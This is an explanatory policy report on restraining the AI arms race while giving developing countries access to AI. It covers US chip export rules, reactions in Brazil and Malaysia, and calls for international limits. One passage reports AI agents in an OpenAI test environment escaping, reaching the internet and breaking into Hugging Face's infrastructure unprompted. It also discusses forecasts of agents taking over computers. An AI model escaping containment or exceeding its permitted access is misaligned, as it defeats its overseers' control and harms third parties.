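# Restraining the AI arms race while giving developing countries fair access to AI

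## Two aims and why they conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on its own. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and each government wants its own country to lead. Many scientists, officials and AI executives want restraint, meaning agreed or imposed limits on who may develop such systems, how fast and how far. Poorer countries want access, meaning the chips, data centres, models and skills they need to use AI in clinics, on farms and in public offices, along with some control over the systems they come to depend on. Both aims have wide support, but they conflict, largely because both depend on the same few companies and governments.

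### The terms

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a book-length study of AI in poorer countries, defines the term in much the same way in its glossary. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, and older abilities become cheap. Late in 2022, a user paid about $20 to process a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT. Two years later, the price was $0.07. A country can therefore have good, affordable AI and still be far from the frontier.

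*Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run a model. Training happens before release and takes enormous amounts of compute for frontier models. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a little each time somebody asks a question, but the total can grow very large as use spreads. Most of this work happens on *AI chips*, specialised processors of which the best known are the graphics processing units that the US company Nvidia designs. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter in an earlier report on digital development, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market between 70 and 95 percent. Taiwan leads in manufacturing the chips, and the most advanced factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build and that cost $220 million or more each. A government with influence over any of these firms can strongly affect who gets AI.

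An *open-weight model* is one whose weights are published, so anyone with enough compute can download, run and adapt it. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and developers have built regional models such as Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION on open models. For a country with little money, this is the cheapest way to get a capable system of its own. But the country still needs computers to run the system, and according to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

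*Developing countries* are the low- and middle-income ones, which have 6.8 billion people between them. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person. For the year to June 2026, an economy counted as low-income at $1,135 or less per person, and as high-income above $13,935. The groups change slightly every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) reports that Viet Nam and the Philippines rose to upper-middle-income in 2026, while Togo left the lowest group mainly because a census showed that it had fewer people than statisticians had thought. The category is broad enough to include China, an upper-middle-income country and one of the two leading AI powers, but people who argue about access for developing countries usually mean developing countries other than China.

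### What kind of race, and in what sense uncontrolled

People use "AI arms race" for three contests that overlap.

Among companies, the "arms race" is a metaphor for competition over customers, talent and the best model. Five US firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) plan to spend about $775 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina.

States are racing for overall leadership in AI because they expect it to bring growth, security and influence. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, and China has announced export controls on rare earths, the metals needed to make chips, though it suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026. *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (Muğurtay, 2024) describes unequal access to AI as an externality of these commercial and political contests, meaning a cost that competitors impose on outsiders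 without having to take it into account.

Armed forces are competing to put AI into weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, and this is the only one of the three contests that is literally an arms race. The same companies often supply all three. In 2026 the US government classified Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contests still need different remedies. A cap on the size of training runs would slow the companies building the most advanced models but do little about a drone that runs on a small, old model.

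Many laws already govern AI. California enacted 13 AI bills in 2025, China has binding rules for generative AI services, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI commits its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights and democratic processes. The race is still uncontrolled in the sense that the leading states have not agreed on any limit to how capable their systems may become, or how quickly. They also have no way to verify that others are keeping their word, so a government that slowed its own companies today could not know whether its rival had done the same.

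### How unevenly AI capacity is spread

Data-centre capacity is the most direct measure of which countries can run AI domestically. The figures below come from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), with those for cloud services taken from its chapter on compute.

| Measure | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world co-location data-centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
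| Share of US cloud computing exports bought, 2023 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| People who use the internet | 93% | no figure | 54% | 27% |

High-income countries have only 17 percent of the world's people, so the top row shows a lopsided split, and it probably understates the gap. It counts co-location centres, which rent space to many customers, but leaves out the halls that the largest technology companies build for themselves, where much frontier training takes place. Four US companies hold around 70 percent of that self-built capacity worldwide, according to a column from Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI). Capacity is also measured in megawatts, which show how much power a building can draw but not which chips it contains. The World Bank describes its data on the compute divide as only indicative, since companies guard the details and countries have no common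 way of reporting them.

Countries without data centres can rent compute abroad. Judging by the second row, this has not closed much of the gap, though in principle it might. US providers account for an estimated 87 percent of world cloud exports, and their sales to low-income countries round to zero. Barely a quarter of people in those countries are online, so cloud services have few customers there.

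Private investment is even more concentrated. AI companies received $344.7 billion of it in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies in the United States received $285.9 billion, or 83 percent. China followed with $12.4 billion, the United Kingdom with $5.9 billion and India with $4.1 billion. China and India were the only developing countries in the top fifteen. The Chinese figure omits state money, but by one estimate that the index cites, government funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

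Despite that spending, the United States led in performance by less than three percentage points in the spring of 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported from the same index. American and Chinese models had swapped first place several times since early 2025, according to the report. Because the gap is so small, both countries have reason to fear a pause.

Use of AI has spread far more evenly than the means of producing it. The World Bank found that more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. This access may be enough for many purposes, but a foreign company runs the model and can change the terms of access, and its home government can override them.

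### Where the aims collide

A health ministry may want software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, because the world's shortage of radiologists is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries. To run such tools nationwide, along with language models for schools and tax offices, its government may want a national data centre full of AI chips. Those chips can also train a rival's model. Neither the seller nor the official who licenses the sale can tell from the hardware how it will be used, and the use may change from month to month. Knowing where the chips are helps little, because their owner can rent them over the internet to customers anywhere. A state that tries to hold back a competitor by denying it chips, as the United States has done with its export rules, therefore has a motive to limit sales to other countries too.

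How much the two aims conflict depends on the scale of computing involved, which both sides of the argument tend to overlook. The world's most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2025, xAI's Colossus in the United States, contained an estimated $7 billion or more of hardware. A clinic's diagnostic tool needs far less, and much of what the World Bank calls "small AI" runs on ordinary devices. The conflict hardly affects such uses. It begins when a country wants enough compute to serve millions of people or to train its own models, as many governments now do.

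Rivalry between major powers also gives developing countries access to AI, which complicates any attempt to end the rivalry. According to the World Bank, these powers promote their AI abroad because each added user lowers the average cost and because controlling the infrastructure helps them make their rules the global standard. The American AI Exports Program, started in July 2025, offers allies a "full stack" of hardware, models and software. China's Digital Silk Road has aimed since 2015 to build networks, data centres and smart cities in developing countries. Muğurtay, citing a database from the US research organisation RAND, counts 155 Chinese AI projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, including surveillance systems that governments could use against their critics.

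A country that accepts such an offer gets something useful but is also drawn into one camp, even if the pressure is never stated. States with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, early, while those closer to the United States held back or stayed out. The World Bank sees a similar pattern in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative of 2025 on AI supply chains, whose signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade. Of the signatories the Bank names, only India and the Philippines are developing countries.

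Competition between the United States and China for clients in developing countries makes restraint harder in two ways. Each new client brings one side revenue, data and influence, which gives the other a reason to try harder. Governments that benefit from the rivalry may also not want it to end, because an agreement to slow down might weaken Washington's and Beijing's reasons for offering cheap models and subsidised data centres. But governments also compete to attract foreign companies. India has promised foreign cloud and data-centre operators a tax holiday until 2047, and poorer governments that compete in this way can give away much of what they hoped to gain.

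Countries also differ in how much say they have over the rules for AI. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body compared seven international AI governance initiatives, excluding regional ones and the UN's own. Seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every initiative, while 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. Since then, 49 African countries have endorsed a common declaration on AI, but it is a non-binding statement of strategy. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026), an opinion essay in *TIME*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

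Countries that have no part in writing the rules on AI are still affected by them, because the rules reach beyond the borders of the states that write them. US controls apply to American chips even after they go abroad, Chinese controls extend to foreign goods with Chinese inputs, and a cloud provider can be subject to its home country's law wherever its servers are. A limit on frontier AI would reach further. If a few states agreed that nobody may train a model above some level of ability without permission, countries that had never built one would lose the right to try before they were able to. But a smaller group can agree faster, and people who think the danger is close care a lot about speed. They can fairly argue that a farmer in Malawi has as much to lose from a catastrophe as an engineer in California. That is a good reason to want a limit, but it doesn't explain why the farmer's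 government should have no vote on where the limit is set.

### Where they agree

Countries with little AI capacity still suffer from AI failures and misuse, and they are poorly equipped to judge either. In December 2025, hackers used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents tied to 195 million taxpayer records. Two months later, Amazon researchers reported that attackers using widely available AI tools had breached 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. The main international forum for incident response includes more than 500 teams from high-income countries, but only six low-income countries have a team in it.

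Accidents can be harder to notice than attacks. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data reflected testing practices in high-income countries. Someone local has to be able to check for such errors. As of mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only low-income country among them. Stanford HAI also counted 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024, but the count depends partly on how closely people monitor AI, and it probably misses most incidents in places where few people do.

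Here restraint and access support each other. Requiring developers to test their systems and disclose what they find helps a ministry that has no testers of its own. With trained staff and compute, that ministry can also catch faults that a laboratory in California would miss, and help check an international agreement instead of taking its terms on trust. The overlap has limits. A cap on future models would not have stopped the Mexican attackers, who used a commercial product, but better defences might have.

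Five positions differ on how to pursue both aims. The first is to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies and control who gets advanced chips. The second, which gained prominence with the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, is to put international limits on frontier AI itself. The third is to grant access in return for safety commitments that outsiders can check. The fourth is to put access first, through the United Nations, the BRICS group of emerging economies and Chinese offers of cooperation. The fifth is for countries to build national and regional capacity so that they depend less on the United States or China. Supporters of these positions disagree about values, but much of the dispute is about four questions of fact and judgement: whether wider access intensifies the race, what poorer countries would lose if frontier AI slowed, whether earlier bargains of access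 for restraint have held, and whether the United States and China would accept any limits.

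## The case for keeping a lead and controlling who gets chips

A company that spends six months testing a dangerous model before releasing it loses six months to any competitor that skips the tests. People who want the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI argue that if American developers are well ahead, their government can order them to stop and fix a problem, and they will still be ahead when they resume. If a Chinese laboratory is only a few weeks behind, the same order would give up the lead, and no president is likely to sign it. Supporters also argue that an agreement with Beijing cannot make such pauses possible as long as neither side can check whether the other is complying.

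A lead has to depend on something a government can control. Researchers change employers and published methods spread within weeks, but advanced chips are physical goods, and the US government has influence over the few firms that make the best ones. A rival without enough chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users. The Trump administration, the House select committee on China and many security analysts share this reasoning, although they disagree about how strict the controls should be.

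The United States introduced its first broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. According to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, the leaders of both countries believe that AI will be critical to military and economic power. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also makes the best commercial AI available to its armed forces, so controls aimed only at the military would be much less effective. This is why the rules apply to Chinese companies in general, including online retailers. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules in November 2026, it listed cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation among the uses it feared, according to Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026).

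Other countries are mainly customers in this plan. The Commerce Department runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and in announcing the November rule BIS (2026) spoke of "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Sales abroad help pay for the next generation of American chips and models, and a ministry that uses American systems has not gone to a Chinese supplier. The plan denies chips to China but lets other countries buy them as long as they do not pass on the chips or their computing power. Enforcing that condition has brought developing countries under the controls.

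### From 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this a mistake, because a manufacturer could understate the connection speed or make it adjustable after the sale. Officials also underestimated how far a developer could get by linking many weaker chips.

In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its chip export rules and made total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power, the main test for which chips to restrict. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. In comments published the same day, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, described a difficult balance between cutting China off and not "unduly constraining American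 businesses" (CNAS 2023).

Under the 2023 rules, a seller also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But the rules did not expressly cover computing power, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100, Nvidia's best-known AI chip, could apparently still rent time on one in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review (2026).

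Under the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world, in January 2025, with most duties due to start on 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, all of them rich, could buy chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Everyone else, including every developing country not under an embargo, got a national quota, with extra room for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. A customer in this middle tier could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also controlled the export of weights from the most advanced closed models.

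The rule never came into use. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the Trump administration told officials a few days before the May deadline not to enforce it, complaining that it had lowered dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". But the administration had no replacement ready, and over the next eighteen months some policy changes tightened controls while others loosened them.

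In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China and Macau with case-by-case review, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That same month the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over computing that foreigners rent through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill has not become law. BIS sent the White House a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News. At the end of May, BIS confirmed in guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5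 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so BIS may still change it and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers. It replaces the quota for most of the world with two main controls on where computing power goes, and tightens checks on foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs.

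One control covers data centres everywhere. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of such companies. The lawyers' summary in the National Law Review (2026) sets out how far this reaches:

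- The count covers computing power at one site or across "linked" sites that share work, so an operator cannot escape it by splitting a customer between buildings.
- If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived, it needs permission then.
- A supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not hand these over, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

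Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt, but systems that generate text, images or code are not.

China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 embargoed countries, among them Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Yemen. Companies from these countries face the same limit on renting as Alibaba, and direct sales to them still face a presumption of refusal. Few of them need that much computing power today, but some of the world's poorest countries are now subject to limits that Washington designed for China.

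The other control applies by destination. Advanced chips sent to or within Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that they will end up with forbidden users. BIS decides case by case, considering national security, how well the country's own export controls work and how far its authorities cooperate with the United States. It can add other countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences, with an exception for approved companies, though other law firms' summaries do not mention this.

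This second control requires no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The supplier reports each month what it shipped, how powerful the chips were and where they went. The rationale is that the US government can question an American parent company directly and punish it under American law. A Brazilian or Malaysian competitor gets no exemption, even if it keeps good records.

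### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 16,000. At that figure, 12 million TPP equals 750 chips. The National Law Review commentary, using the more exact figure of 15,832, gives 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

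These would fill a small hall and draw around a megawatt. That is enough for a university or a national language service with modest traffic, but far too little for a frontier training run. Because BIS fixed the limit in TPP, it allows fewer chips as they become more powerful, such as 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. The limit is also less than half of the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance, though the two measure different things. The allowance capped what one customer could buy in a year without a licence, while the new limit counts the computing power that a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries.

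### Two buyers in Brazil

Suppose a public university in Brazil wants eight servers, or 64 H100s, to train a model on Portuguese medical records. The sale needs a licence because the chips are on the controlled list, Brazil is one of the five destinations, and the university has no American parent. The order comes to about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the limit for data centres, but the licence for Brazil has no such threshold. BIS then weighs the order on factors including Brazil's export controls and cooperation with Washington, which the university can't change.

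The Brazilian government may also have to wait for American permission to buy chips, even if it has the money and a chosen supplier, according to Queiroz (2026) in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. The national scientific computing laboratory plans to spend about R$1 billion on computing capacity for AI, which could take thousands of accelerators. If the laboratory got 3,000 H100s and later wanted to let a Chinese company use 800 of them, it would need a further licence.

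Suppose an American cloud company wants 10,000 H100s for a data centre near São Paulo. Because its headquarters are in the US, it needs no licence to bring them into Brazil, and its supplier files monthly reports. But the worldwide control on data centres has no exemption for American operators, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. If the company rents 700 chips to one Chinese customer, the total is 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. If it then rents another 100 to a second Chinese customer at a linked site, the total passes 12.6 million and it needs a licence for that service. Shipments of new chips to the site would also need a licence.

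ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has links to a large data-centre complex under construction at Pecém in north-eastern Brazil. Such a centre could qualify for the exception for recommendation systems if it were used only to rank videos for users, but not if it were used to train a chatbot.

The university could easily avoid the wait by renting the 64 chips it needs from the nearby American company. It would get its model quickly, but it would depend on a foreign supplier's prices and terms, which many universities and governments hope to escape by buying their own machines.

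### Selling American AI abroad

The United States also promotes sales through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump set up by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre and cloud services, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses which packages can get diplomatic support and federal loans, guarantees and insurance. The packages must comply with export controls, so a sale to a Brazilian-owned data centre would still need its licence.

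For a poor country, the financing matters most, because a government that can't borrow cheaply has little use for permission to buy. Low- and lower-middle-income countries buy almost none of the cloud services that US companies sell abroad. The programme would succeed for them if that share clearly rose, and signing deals with allies that already buy American technology would not raise it.

The November rule may do more to promote American suppliers in the five listed countries than any subsidy. Customers have a reason to choose American cloud companies where local firms have to wait for licences and the American companies do not.

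### How the affected countries responded

Malaysia had the most to lose, since data centres have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, and its government chose to cooperate. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to obey the American rules, which he said would give investors "clear direction". He also promised to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained its requirements. But he said Malaysia had seen no evidence of its tenants re-exporting chips, and he asked for names and shipping documents.

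The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the damage. Analysts at the bank CIMB estimated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumed six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Malaysian economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so even this would be a small loss, although it would fall heavily on one industry.

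Malaysia is also building the oversight that BIS wants. In July 2026 it added requirements for the export and transit of American AI chips, and it plans a law requiring data centres to declare how many controlled chips they import. But in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the trade ministry admitted that it did not yet have operators' details on their Chinese customers. An analyst, Royce Tan, said that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

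Singapore, the one high-income country of the five, said it was studying the rule and asked for "trusted access" for its companies. Since February 2025, its authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that denies evading US controls. They asked Supermicro, the American maker of the servers in question, for information but got little, according to the digital minister, Josephine Teo, in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. This doesn't show that Supermicro did anything wrong, but it is awkward for the US government, which treats American ownership as a reason for trust under the rule and judges other governments by how well they cooperate.

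Brazil's government stressed that the rule was "not a prohibition" and set up a task force under two ministers to measure its effect. The software industry association, ABES, warned of unequal competition between Brazilian firms and American subsidiaries and of harm to universities, but it too wanted negotiation, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Washington said it listed Brazil because the country's data centres were growing rapidly and the Chinese firm Huawei had a cloud business there. It did not accuse Brazil of deliberately sending chips to China, and Queiroz notes that the published rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of a specific case there.

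### Objections and replies

Many people in the affected countries object mainly to the loss of sovereignty. Brazil wants its own computing capacity so that it depends less on foreigners, but a foreign official must now approve every advanced American chip it buys for this purpose. The rule also gives Washington ways to apply pressure beyond licensing. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, barriers on other kinds of chips or a worse classification in the American control system.

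Supporters reply that a licence is not a ban, and that no country has a right to another's most sensitive technology. They can also say that a government can improve its position by policing exports properly, as Malaysia is starting to do. This reply is fair but incomplete, because BIS judges the country as well as the buyer, so a university with spotless records could lose its chips over a quarrel between presidents. How often that happens will depend on how BIS handles applications. The week the rule came out, the Brazilian government said it could not yet assess the effect on imports.

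Critics also fear that the controls will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. A buyer who waits months for Nvidia chips may sign with Huawei, and Huawei's presence then becomes a reason to keep the country on the list. Supporters answer that Chinese firms cannot yet make enough good chips to replace American ones, but that depends on how far China lags. BIS also warned in May 2025 guidance that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips may itself break American rules. Anyone in the five countries can still rent computing power from American cloud providers. That should keep many customers who only want the service, but it is much less likely to keep those who want to own the machines, including most governments building national data centres.

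Some of the trouble comes from Washington's inconsistency. The administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. A Chinese company may now get a case-by-case review for that chip, much as a Brazilian university does, though the Chinese company faces extra conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the sales will help China develop better frontier models. People who take the argument for a lead seriously tend to dislike this policy most. It is also hard for the United States to tell Brazil that 64 chips are a security risk while letting Nvidia sell the same class of chip to China.

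The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that the 2023 rules already covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the capacity, and it invites violators to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has authority for every part of the new rule. A successful court challenge could reopen the gap, and companies from Johor to São Paulo are investing billions without knowing whether the rule will last.

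A remaining objection is that a lead gives American developers room to be careful, but nothing in the November rule requires them to use it. They also continue to compete with one another regardless of what China does, though the lead is supposed to ease that competition. Supporters answer that a government with a lead can impose such requirements later, and that one that had fallen behind would not have that option. That is true, but it means chip controls are only half of a policy for restraint. The lead may also be too small to give developers much room, because the best American and Chinese models were almost level in Stanford's index in the spring of 2026, after more than three years of controls.

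## The case for international limits on frontier AI

Supporters of international limits think the main danger is the race itself, rather than the wrong country getting ahead, so they don't think keeping a lead is enough. If every developer is afraid of falling behind, they may all build systems that none of them can control. A system that escaped control in California would do as much harm as one that escaped in Hangzhou, and the leading country would probably face the problem first. On this view, limits have to bind every frontier developer, whichever country is ahead.

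The argument covers armed forces as well as companies. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Hunt warns that states racing for a military advantage could lose control of the systems in which they have embedded AI, and adds that no nation has an interest in that.

A country that paused frontier AI development alone would achieve little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. If a limit therefore has to hold everywhere, it has to include developing countries that build no frontier models, such as Kenya and Indonesia, and their governments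 will want to know what they get for joining.

### What prompted the calls of September 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that they wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI began improving itself faster than people could oversee it. They were not asking for an immediate pause.

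By then an incident at OpenAI had made the worry concrete. The company was running a group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in a closed test environment. According to Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, the agents got out, reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications.

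In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost little, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it should be clear by September 2027 whether it was right.

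Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, with their own offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

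OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

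Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. Huang said existing liability law should come before any new rules, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). Zuckerberg argued that companies have enough reason to be careful because customers want trustworthy models and developers face large claims if their products cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

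The delays at Meta and OpenAI show that companies sometimes pause without being ordered to, but OpenAI's pause on Astra lasted only about two weeks. Liability compensates people only after they are harmed, and only if they can prove who caused the harm. A ministry in Nairobi that lost its tax records to a stray AI agent might have to sue in an American court.

Others suspected the motives of the executives who wanted to slow down. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent testing but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," Dorsey wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Ramos, a former UNESCO official, welcomed the appeal but objected to companies deciding how much risk everyone else should accept. Both objections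 are good reasons for governments to set the limits.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal by political leaders. The text and the names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
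- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold, an agreed level of ability that calls for action.

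The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most of the countries are rich, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova also signed, as did Türkiye, whose income is close to the World Bank's high-income line. No low-income country signed, nor did India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria. The United States, China, Britain and France were also absent (Hindustan Times, 2026), so the companies developing the most advanced AI answer mainly to governments that did not sign.

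For Kenya or South Africa, the appeal offers a say in a future institution and help with judging AI systems. The leaders also wrote that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they specified access only to expertise and evaluation and promised no chips, models or money.

Signing the appeal committed nobody to much, because it sets no thresholds and creates no agency or binding rule. Governments would have to negotiate all of these. Three days later, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre welcomed the talk of pacing and capacity-building at the UN but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

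### From speed limits to a halt

Amodei's plan is stricter than the leaders' appeal because it would slow development as well as test the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up from November, outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. But Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The plan also keeps export controls on China. A developing country could therefore face both American chip licences and slower frontier development.

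A separate campaign seeks to ban the most dangerous uses and abilities of AI. In September 2025 the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN, with more than 200 prominent supporters. According to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, they wanted binding safeguards by 2026 against dangers ranging from autonomous weapons to engineered pandemics. As of early December 2026, governments have agreed on none. Such bans would restrict poorer countries little, since few of them seek the uses or abilities that would be banned.

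By early October 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts had called for a global moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They included free-expression groups and people who work on AI. The Nigerian organisation Media Rights Agenda announced its support in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

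Their target was all frontier AI. Hunt wants a moratorium only on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Tens of thousands of people signed a similar demand in late 2025. In practice the two aims may require similar limits, because nobody can say in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. A government serious about preventing one would have to stop AI development well short of it.

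### The draft agreement, article by article

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have drafted such a ban. Their draft has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

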